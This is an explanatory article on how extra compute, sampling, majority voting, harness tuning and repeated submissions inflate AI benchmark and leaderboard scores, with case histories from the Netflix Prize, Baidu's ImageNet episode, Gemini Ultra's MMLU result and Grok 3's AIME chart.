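# Competition for AI Leaderboard Positions and the Compute Spent on Small Score Gains

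## How extra compute and engineering raise a benchmark score

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their results on a shared test, or benchmark. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks (exam questions, bugs in real software, visual puzzles) and a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Developers quote these scores when they launch a model, and a high place brings customers and prestige. Benchmarks also influence research and its funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on which the AI methods of the day could not beat simple statistical ones. The result helped cause a long slump in AI research.

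Training a better model is the obvious way to climb a leaderboard, but it is slow and expensive. A developer can instead have the same model generate more reasoning before it answers, or have it answer every question many times and submit one of the answers. A developer can also test many variants and publish the highest result, or rebuild the software around the model to suit a particular test.

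### What goes into a score

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a typical modern benchmark. It has 66 tasks, which an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. It is one of nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and counts for 10% of the total. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm runs each task three times and uses a suite of automatic tests to grade each attempt as a pass or fail. The metric is pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves when it gets one scored attempt at each. The firm averages the three runs to reduce the effect of luck, so a task that the system solves in only one of them counts as a third of a success.

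A benchmark score depends on the harness, the number of attempts and the grader as well as on the model. The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software around the model during a test: the prompts, tools, memory handling, retries and limits. The grader decides whether an answer is correct, and may be an answer key, a set of software tests or a second language model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who tests an agent is testing a model and a harness together, and Epoch AI's *terminal bench* page lists its results by pairs of model and agent software.

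Two scores on the same benchmark can come from different test setups, even when the benchmark is very simple. The research group Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The programs used different prompts, and their default temperatures (which control how random a model's output is) ranged from 0 to 1. The average score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, a spread that could easily be chance on so few questions.

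The differences are larger when the model acts as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Harness effects in 2026 were larger still, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed. The tasks included can also vary. Infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. For open models, scores also depend on which company hosts the model. Some hosts cut answers short, and one did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so all three levels performed the same.

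The hardware used to run a benchmark can also affect the score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic engineers ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the computing resources available to each task. The model scored 6 percentage points higher in the most generous set-up than in the strictest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it helped the agent solve more tasks, for example by letting it install large software packages that would otherwise have exhausted the memory. The Terminal-Bench maintainers later used the same method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0. Anthropic advises distrusting any lead of less than 3 percentage points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

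Running every system in one standard set-up removes much of this variation but underrates models that work best with their own tools. Epoch AI considers it legitimate both to compare models in a standard set-up and to use the leading commercial product to find out what the frontier can do.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and most have a reasoning effort setting that controls how long they do this. More effort usually raises the score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, describes this as a general pattern. It adds that the trade-off depends on the subject and can be especially steep in advanced mathematics, and it recommends that evaluators publish the setting with the result.

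Testing a model that reasons at length can be expensive. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* includes an early comparison of OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, with GPT-4o, which answered without explicit reasoning. Across seven benchmarks, o1 produced more than 44 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost $2,767 to test, while GPT-4o produced about 5.5 million and cost $109. The o1 run used about eight times as many tokens but cost 25 times as much, because o1 also cost more per token. The comparison shows the price of long reasoning, but because these were different models, it can't isolate how much the extra reasoning raised the scores.

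A score is called pass@1 whether the model reasons for an hour or answers immediately, so readers can't see the difference in compute unless the table lists cost or tokens.

### Many attempts and one answer

A model's output is partly random, so a second attempt at a question can produce a different answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so at least one is correct about 97% of the time. In general, if each attempt has a chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging this over all the tasks in a benchmark gives pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

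Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate it. The naive way is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this gives too low a result on average. The standard remedy is to collect n attempts, count the correct ones (c), and work out what fraction of all possible groups of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

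Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. With 3 correct answers in 10 attempts and k = 5, the naive formula gives 83% and the unbiased formula gives 92%.

A model that averages 30% on a whole benchmark would reach the 97% with ten attempts only if every task were equally hard for it. If it always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, it gains nothing from ten attempts. Real systems fall in between. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the coding model DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Had every task been equally hard, pass@5 would have been about 88%. The figure a customer who needs reliability would want is the share of tasks the model could be expected to solve five times out of five, which was only 15.5%.

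pass@k also assumes that somebody knows which attempt was right. A user with ten conflicting answers and no answer key is not much better off than before. To turn many attempts into one submission a developer needs a selector: a test, model or rule that chooses among the candidates without seeing the key.

The simplest selector is majority voting, which launch charts often label cons@k, for consensus. The system samples k answers and submits the most common one. If the wrong answers are scattered, a correct answer that turns up 30% of the time will be the most common, and will win more reliably as k grows. But suppose the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and scatters the remaining 30%. A vote among ten samples then picks the right answer about 35% of the time (with ties decided by coin flip), slightly better than a single attempt. With a hundred samples that drops to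 about 11%, and with a thousand it is practically zero, even though the chance that at least one sample is correct approaches 100%.

The other common method is best-of-n selection, in which the system produces n candidates and submits the one a selector rates highest. The selector is often a reward model, a model trained to score answers.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far apart the two quantities can drift. They took 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions, and drew 10,000 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model of the time. Coverage, which is their name for pass@k, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried majority voting, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range the largest improvement from any of these was from 40.50%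 to 41.41%. A hundred times the compute had bought less than one point. (The abstract places the plateau beyond several hundred samples, the body of the paper at around 100.)

Code looked more promising because software tests can check it automatically. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, above the 43% that was then the best single-attempt result. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model also cost less than one with GPT-4o, solving 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total, compared with 24% for $39. But an issue counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own grading tests. A competitor who can't run those tests has to choose an attempt some other way, so the 56% is best read as an upper limit.

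*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) later explained the plateau by proving that the accuracy of majority voting converges to a limit that depends only on how the model distributes its answers. Weighting the votes by a reward model raises the limit if the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) compares the limits of voting and coverage. Voting can get only the questions where the model's most common answer is right, while coverage can grow to include every question the model could ever answer correctly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the gradual climb in coverage to the mix of problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average over a benchmark shrinks much more slowly when there is a long tail of problems that the model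 almost never gets right.

A selector that makes mistakes also limits accuracy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, more sampling cannot lower the rate at which it does so, and accuracy stays below a fixed bound however many samples are drawn. In the simple model in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the system submits a random candidate from those the checker accepts. If the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, then for every 100 candidates on the earlier 30% question, it accepts 27 correct ones and 14 wrong ones. The submission is therefore right about 66% of the time. Ten attempts are enough to reach about that accuracy, and more do not raise it further. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong submissions are penalized, the best number of attempts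 was often below ten.

Better selectors have been hard to build. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that voting is already close to perfect on questions where most samples are correct. A better selector therefore has to improve results on the other questions without losing accuracy on these. In the planning tasks of *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a purpose-built checker chose a correct plan in 90 of the 181 cases where the vote was wrong but a correct plan ranked among the top three, compared with about 66 for random choice. But across all the contested cases it also overturned 175 correct decisions, and the system ended up worse than with plain voting. Voting does badly when a question has many valid answers, because they split the vote. In a causal reasoning example from *When Many Answers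 Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), voting scored 8.2% against a coverage of 23.1%, and a much larger model acting as judge scored only 8.6%.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports that one checker added 7.94 points over voting on a test of video understanding. That checker was a different model from the one producing the answers, and the paper warns that a checker can beat voting simply by being better at answering the questions. A leaderboard entry built this way gets some of its score from a second model.

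### The best of many noisy scores

Trying many variants and reporting the best works even if none of the variants is any better than the others, because every score contains luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of similar questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of that score, meaning the typical size of its chance deviation, is

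√(p(1 − p) / n)

On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a score of 77% has a standard error of 3.0 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from about 71% to 83%, and the spread that Epoch AI saw between prompts fits inside it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so its scores are noisier. A system that solves half of them on a single run has a standard error of about 6 points. Repeating each task three times reduces the error from random variation between attempts, but not the error from the choice of tasks. If the chance of solving each task is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as Miller assumes for illustration, the standard error falls only to about 4.6 points.

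Scores are less precise when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than their separate errors suggest, because models tend to get the same questions wrong and an analyst can compare them question by question. Even so, *evalci* (2026), a paper describing a software library for such calculations, notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

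Repeating the same test shows how much a score depends on luck. Bjarnason and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness, did not eliminate the variation. In one combination, the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Its best run scored 26.4%, so a developer who published only that run would have gained 2.5 points over the average without changing anything.

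Statistical theory predicts a gain of about this size. A single run is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, but the highest of several is a run that somebody picked for its luck. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected maximum of N equally good runs lies this far above their true mean:

| Number of runs or variants (N) | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain in points if the standard deviation is 1.4 |
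| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tries; going from 10 to 100 tries adds only about one more standard deviation. The gain is larger on small benchmarks because their scores are noisier. If the variants differ in quality, the winner is probably one of the better ones, but its score still overstates how good it is. Rerunning the winner and reporting only the new score removes the part of the bias that comes from lucky attempts. A rerun does not correct for a variant that happened to suit these particular questions; that requires testing it on questions that weren't used to choose it.

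### Engineering for one test

A team that tunes a harness usually changes a prompt, adds a tool or allows another retry, runs the benchmark, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks optimising for the test in this way. The NAAIMES guide calls tuning on the same data used for the reported score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. It recommends splitting the tasks into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for a single final measurement.

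Some tuning is reasonable, because a bad prompt or a missing tool can hide what a model can do. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, which simulates customer service, differed by 23 points between its own programming interface and the standard one. The higher score is more informative if customers use the interface that produced it.

Other changes raise a system's score on the benchmark without making it more useful elsewhere. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations describes an audit of Terminal-Bench that found tasks requiring a script but not specifying where to save it, although the grader checked for it in one particular place. A harness that always saved scripts there would have gained points on those tasks, but the change would not have helped with other work. Rerunning the benchmark would not have removed the gain, because it didn't depend on luck. The gain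 would also have appeared under the NAAIMES split if the tasks held back for the final measurement had the same flaw, so the only way to detect it would be to test the system on a different benchmark.

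## The Netflix Prize and the 2015 ImageNet contest

Contestants put a lot of time and computing power into small leaderboard gains well before language models existed. In the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, they spent mostly their own time, and gained the last fractions of a percent by combining hundreds of models. In 2015 a team from the Chinese search company Baidu took the lead on ImageNet, an image recognition test, by using a purpose-built supercomputer and making far more submissions than the rules allowed.

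### The Netflix Prize

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It published about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, given by 480,189 customers to 17,770 titles, and withheld another 2.8 million for contestants to predict. Netflix scored entries by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true ratings, so lower was better. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports an RMSE of about 1.05 for predicting each film's average rating and 0.9525 for Cinematch. Reaching the target of 0.8572 therefore meant improving on Cinematch by about as much as Cinematch had improved on simple averages.

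*The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) explains that each leaderboard score revealed enough about the hidden ratings that a team could, in some circumstances, use it to game the system. Netflix knew of this risk and split the hidden ratings at random into two halves without revealing which was which. The public leaderboard showed the RMSE on one half, the quiz set, but the prize depended on the other, the test set. Netflix also scored each team at most once a day.

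Progress was fast at first. After one year BellKor, a team of three researchers at AT&T Labs, won a $50,000 interim prize with an improvement of 8.43%. Reaching the 10% required for the grand prize took almost two more years.

| System | Sets of predictions combined | RMSE on the quiz set | Improvement on Cinematch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cinematch | – | 0.9514 | – |
| 2007 interim prize | 107 | 0.8712 | 8.43% |
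| 2008 interim prize | 207 | 0.8616 | 9.44% |
| 2009 winner | about 800 | 0.8554 | 10.09% |

Some of the later gains came from discoveries about the data, such as how a customer's ratings shift over time. But blending was essential. When models make different mistakes, blending them cancels some of their errors, so even a bad model can improve a good blend. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010) describes a model that used only the day of the week. It performed terribly by itself, but people rate films slightly lower on Mondays, and one team's blend, which had missed this effect, improved noticeably when the team added the model.

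According to *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009), the winners trained models one after another and stopped training each one when the blend's error was lowest, often well after the model's own error had started to rise. For each of ten sets of predictions, they trained 34 models on a cluster of 34 computers. A blend of 18 results, 11 of which were themselves blends of other models, was enough to pass the 10% mark on the quiz set. Adding nearly 800 more results lowered the RMSE by only about 0.0009.

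The Grand Prize Team promised two thirds of any winnings to newcomers, in proportion to how much each improved its score. The team then needed to cut its RMSE by 0.0092, so Sill estimated that a cut of 0.0001, the smallest the leaderboard could show, was worth almost $7,000. Sill had quit a hedge fund job and spent months working on the contest by himself. He joined the team by contributing a cut of more than 0.001.

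By the last day, 26 July 2009, most of the leading teams had merged into two. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its winning entry 24 minutes before the close, according to Netflix (2009), and a rival alliance called The Ensemble followed 20 minutes later. The Ensemble finished ahead on the public leaderboard, with an RMSE of 0.8553 against 0.8554. On the test set, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos scored 0.856704 and The Ensemble 0.856714. Only four decimal places counted under the rules, so the teams tied, and the prize went to the earlier entry.

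Netflix never put the full winning blend into production. Amatriain's *Big & Personal* (2013) gives the company's reasons. When Netflix tested some of the blend's new methods, the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort, and by then the company had also moved on from predicting ratings to other ways of personalising its service. Netflix did adapt the two best algorithms from BellKor's 2007 entry to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and still used them in 2013. Together, the two had an RMSE of 0.88 and provided roughly three quarters of the winners' total improvement.

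Amatriain also suggests that the last part was so hard because the prize target was close to the limit of possible accuracy. People do not rate films consistently, which limits how well anyone can predict their ratings. The contest was still good value for Netflix, which paid only for the result. "You're getting Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour", said Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, as quoted in CRN's *Researchers Solve Netflix Challenge, Win $1 Million Prize*.

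### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network easily beat the other systems in the annual ImageNet contest. According to Quanta Magazine, this set off the deep learning boom. The main task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the usual measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among a system's five best guesses. Between contests, researchers could submit new systems at most twice a week to a server that held the hidden answers.

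Google won the 2014 contest with an error of 6.66%. Baidu then reported 5.98% using Minwa, a supercomputer of 36 machines with four graphics processors each, according to *Deep Learning Algorithms with Applications to Video Analytics for A Smart City* (2015). In *Deep Image*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) lowered Baidu's figure to 4.58%, which they called the best result to date and better than human performance. The Register (2015) put Google at 4.8% and Microsoft at 4.94%, so Baidu led Google by 0.22 percentage points.

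On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that an unnamed group had used multiple accounts to get around the limit of two submissions a week. A second notice from ImageNet (2015), on 2 June, identified the group as Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed fewer than 50 over the whole period.

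The organisers said this gave Baidu two advantages. The team could try many nearly identical systems and report whichever scored best, which inflates a score through luck alone. It could also use the test results to decide which methods to develop, when it should have used the training and validation data. The organisers concluded that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the team to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months. The press generally reported this request as a ban.

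Ren Wu, the team's leader, apologised for what the team called a mistake and said it had added a note to its paper. Baidu withdrew the results, according to a Slashdot headline, *Baidu Forced To Withdraw Last Month's ImageNet Test Results* (2015). Baidu held an internal inquiry and dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules. He argued that the limit applied to each person, so five co-authors could together have made about 260 submissions. The blog post *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* objects that this interpretation would reward teams for adding members, and that no other team seems to have shared it. Baidu had made more submissions than all the other teams combined.

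The lead would not have lasted anyway. ResNet, a Microsoft system from the same year, reached 3.57%, according to *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018).

### How scores reveal hidden answers

Contestants never see the labels on a test server, but every score reveals a little about them. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* how to collect this information with an attack that requires no ability at the task. An attacker could use it, for example, on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels.

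1. The contestant submits 200 lists of random guesses. Each scores about 50%, typically give or take 0.8 points.
2. The contestant discards every list that scored below 50%. The 100 or so that remain were slightly lucky, and on average they match about 50.6% of the hidden labels.
3. For each label, the contestant takes the majority vote of the remaining lists. Their small advantages add up, while their errors tend to cancel out.
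4. The contestant submits the result of the vote, which scores about 55%.

The final list would still score 50% on any other data, because it consists of coin flips. The best of the 200 lists alone would have scored about 52%. The false gain from voting grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels, so using 800 lists instead of 200 would double the gain and raise the score to about 60%.

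Real contestants start with good models instead of coin flips, but the Netflix winners used leaderboard scores in a related way, and within the rules. To decide how much weight each of their 800 or so sets of predictions should get, they needed to know how closely each one tracked the hidden ratings. For a set of predictions x and true ratings y, with the average subtracted from both, that quantity is

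Σxy = ½ (Σy² + Σx² − Σ(y − x)²)

The team could calculate every term on the right side of the equation. The first came from the spread of the hidden ratings, which was public. The second depended only on the team's own predictions. The third was the square of its leaderboard RMSE, multiplied by the number of ratings. The team could therefore fit its blend to the quiz set almost as well as if it had the answers.

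### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt proposed to limit this leakage by announcing fewer scores. Their method, the Ladder, records each team's best published score. When a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. With a margin of half a point, a team at 80.0% that submits a system scoring 80.3% still sees 80.0%. If its next system scores 80.7%, it sees 80.5%.

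This defeats the random-guessing attack because the contestant can no longer tell which lists were slightly lucky. The margin also limits how often the published score can change. With steps of at least half a point, a score can rise at most 200 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions a team makes. Every other submission returns a score the team already had. Blum and Hardt proved that, leaving aside constants, the error in the published best score stays within (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while on an ordinary leaderboard it can reach √(k/n). The number of submissions, k, matters far less under the Ladder because it enters only through a logarithm.

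The margin is hard to choose because a wide one hides real progress and a narrow one reveals more about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt therefore also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, requiring a new submission to beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. They simulated an attack on a contest with 4,000 labels behind the public leaderboard and another 8,000 held in reserve. The ordinary leaderboard, modelled on the one used by the contest platform Kaggle, quickly became less accurate as submissions accumulated. The Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce.

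The Ladder would not by itself have stopped Baidu. If it keeps a separate record for each account, a team can collect more answers by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 30 accounts would require about 30 times as much data. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that compares each submission with the scores at every rank on the leaderboard, whoever holds them.

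### How much harm reuse did

Reusing a test set has often done much less damage in actual contests than a determined cheat could do with this attack. The Netflix winners improved on Cinematch by 10.09% on the quiz set, which they had used to fit their blend, and by 10.06% on the test set. Their RMSE was 0.0013 worse on the test set than on the quiz set, but most of that gap was apparently because the test ratings were slightly harder to predict, since Cinematch, which was not a contest entry, was also 0.0011 worse there. Töscher and colleagues, on the winning team, had also estimated that fitting 800 weights would make the quiz RMSE look about 0.0007 too good, and they reduced this effect by about 0.0003 by shrinking the weights towards zero.

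Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. They reran all 1,785 valid submissions, from 200 teams, through the Ladder, and the rankings hardly changed. Scores were slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the private data that decided the final ranking.

Later replications on ImageNet supported the same conclusion. When researchers tested existing systems on newly collected images, the rankings largely held, despite years of heavy use of the original data. Blum and Hardt had already offered a possible reason. Researchers who use a test set only to check whether their latest system is clearly better than their previous best, and ignore small differences, are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Hardt has since written a book on benchmarks, which he calls "the mistake that made machine learning", and has studied why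 they drive progress despite their flaws.

Systems with nearly equal scores can change places even when the overall ranking stays much the same, so the replications provide little support for a lead as small as Baidu's. Blum and Hardt used the private data from the Kaggle contest to compare the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

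## Majority voting in launch charts: Gemini Ultra and Grok 3

Netflix and ImageNet scored every entry the same way. Language model developers often run benchmarks themselves and publish the results at launch, so they can choose how many times the model answers each question. That choice decided which company appeared ahead when Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and when Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025.

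### Gemini Ultra on MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, biology and history. Its creators estimated that human experts would score 89.8%, and the best previously published result was 86.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-4. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) listed a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra.

GPT-4's 86.4% came from a common protocol called 5-shot, in which the prompt includes five example questions with their answers and the model then answers once. Google used a new method, uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. For each question, the method works as follows:

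1. The model produces 32 answers, each with its own chain of thought.
2. If a large enough share of them agree on one option, the system submits that option.
3. Otherwise the system ignores all 32 and submits the model's greedy answer, which it gives without written reasoning by choosing the likeliest word at each step.

With a threshold of 60%, for example, the system would accept an option that appeared in 24 of the 32 answers, but not one that appeared in only 12. Google used MMLU's validation questions, which do not count towards the score, to set a separate threshold for each model. The idea was that when a model's answers are inconsistent, its reasoning may be less accurate than its first guess.

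Google also tested GPT-4 with this method. The *Gemini* report gives results for both models under four protocols:

| Protocol | Answers generated per question | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-shot | 1 | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Greedy answer | 1 | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Plain majority vote | 32 | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Uncertainty-routed vote | 32, plus a greedy answer if needed | 90.0% | 87.3% |

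GPT-4 led by 2.7 points under the 5-shot protocol. Gemini Ultra led by almost exactly the same margin with the routed vote, the only one of the four protocols under which it was ahead. The routed vote needed up to 33 answers per question instead of one. The difference in tokens was probably much larger, because a 5-shot answer can be a single letter, while each of the 32 samples included written reasoning.

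Voting by itself gained Gemini only one point over the greedy answer, and the fallback rule added the other five. In the table, the vote beat the greedy answer by roughly 6 points of the total score on questions where Gemini's samples mostly agreed, but lost by roughly 5 on questions where they disagreed. The threshold separated the two groups well enough for the rule to keep the gain and avoid the loss. For GPT-4, the same rule added almost nothing to a plain vote.

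This gain was too large to be luck. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a score of 90% has a standard error of about 0.25 points, and tuning a single threshold leaves little room for overfitting. But the text of the *Gemini* report compared its 90.04% with GPT-4's 5-shot 86.4%, making the lead look like 3.6 points. GPT-4's score with the same method, 87.29%, appeared only in a table and the appendix. The Decoder, a technology news site, called Google's messaging "somewhat misleading".

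The report made a similar comparison on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. It announced a lead of more than 5 points over GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, by comparing a vote among 32 Gemini answers to each question (62.4%) with a single GPT-4V answer (56.8%). With one attempt each, Gemini's lead was 2.6 points.

The routed vote also put Gemini's MMLU score above the estimated score for human experts. Google highlighted this in the report's abstract, and Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told reporters that Gemini was the first model "to outperform human experts" on the test, according to Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also pointed to the 90% barrier, as The Decoder reported. But Gemini beat the experts' estimated score by only 0.24 points, about one standard error.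 Under any of the other three protocols, it would have fallen short by more than 4 points.

Gemini Ultra's MMLU record lasted about a week. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had already developed Medprompt, a prompting method for medical exams that combines several answers from GPT-4, and applied it to MMLU in *Steering at the Frontier*. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls to the model per question and 89.56% with 20, so quadrupling the calls raised the score by less than half a point. Microsoft then added simpler prompts and a rule for choosing between the two kinds of answer, based partly on the model's confidence. This raised the score to 90.10%, which was 0.06 points, or about eight questions, above Gemini.

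Microsoft said the exercise took "just a couple of days", including tests on other benchmarks from Google's launch. GPT-4 beat Gemini's published scores on several of those with simple prompts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Microsoft reported 68.42% for GPT-4 against 53.2% for Gemini. That gap is much better evidence of a difference between the models than a gap of eight questions on MMLU.

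### Grok 3 on AIME 2025

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. The 2025 edition had two papers of 15 problems each, which *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, dates to 6 and 12 February. It was attractive as a benchmark because models trained before then could not have seen the problems. Scores on AIME 2024 were less trustworthy. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on it than their 2025 results would predict, after allowing for how hard humans found each year's problems.

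xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), published a week after the second paper, announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". This was a majority vote among 64 answers to each problem. The accompanying chart also showed single-attempt scores. For OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort, the main rival, it had only a single-attempt score. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures, which convert into numbers of problems as follows:

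| Model | One attempt | Problems out of 30 | Vote among 64 | Problems out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 23.2 | 93.3% | 28.0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 24.6 | 90.8% | 27.2 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | 26.0 | missing | – |

With one attempt each, o3-mini scored higher than both Grok models. Voting added almost five problems to Grok 3's score and put it two problems ahead of o3-mini. A three-problem gain from voting would have put o3-mini ahead again.

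xAI's majority vote required 1,920 answers to 30 problems, or 64 per problem. The o3-mini score came from MathArena, the leaderboard run by Balunovic and colleagues. MathArena has each model attempt every problem four times and averages the results, so the score still measures single-attempt performance.

Even that average was not very precise. MathArena calculates its confidence intervals by treating every answer as a separate trial, so a score of 86.6% on 120 answers has a 95% interval of about 6 points on either side. Grok 3 mini's single-attempt score falls inside that interval, while Grok 3's falls below it. The interval does not include the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

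On 20 February Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, posted that it was disappointing to see the incentives for xAI's team to "cheat and deceive in evals". He called Grok 3 a decent model but claimed that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces both posts and reports an OpenAI employee's complaint that the chart left out o3-mini's score with 64 votes.

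Power's claim about every evaluation was too strong. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Grok 3 mini without the extra compute beat o3-mini at high effort on three other tests: AIME 2024, the science test GPQA and the coding test LiveCodeBench.

xAI also had a reason to hurry. In *Go Grok Yourself*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Musk wanted to claim the smartest model in the world in the short window before OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and the full version of o3. xAI launched Grok 3 while it was still in training, with only a handful of benchmarks. OpenAI had already announced scores for the full o3, but xAI left them off the chart in its launch broadcast.

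### OpenAI's earlier charts

Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published similar charts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, used solid bars for single attempts and shaded extensions for a vote among 64 samples. According to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, readers commonly missed what the shading meant. OpenAI used the same shading in its chart for o3-mini, released a few weeks before Grok 3.

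In OpenAI's o3-mini chart, the extra samples favoured the older model, o1, whereas in xAI's chart they favoured the model being launched. Data Phoenix points out that OpenAI was showing that one attempt by o3-mini could beat o1 even when o1 had 64. OpenAI reported 83.6% on AIME 2024 for o3-mini at high effort, and had earlier reported 83.3% for o1 with 64 votes.

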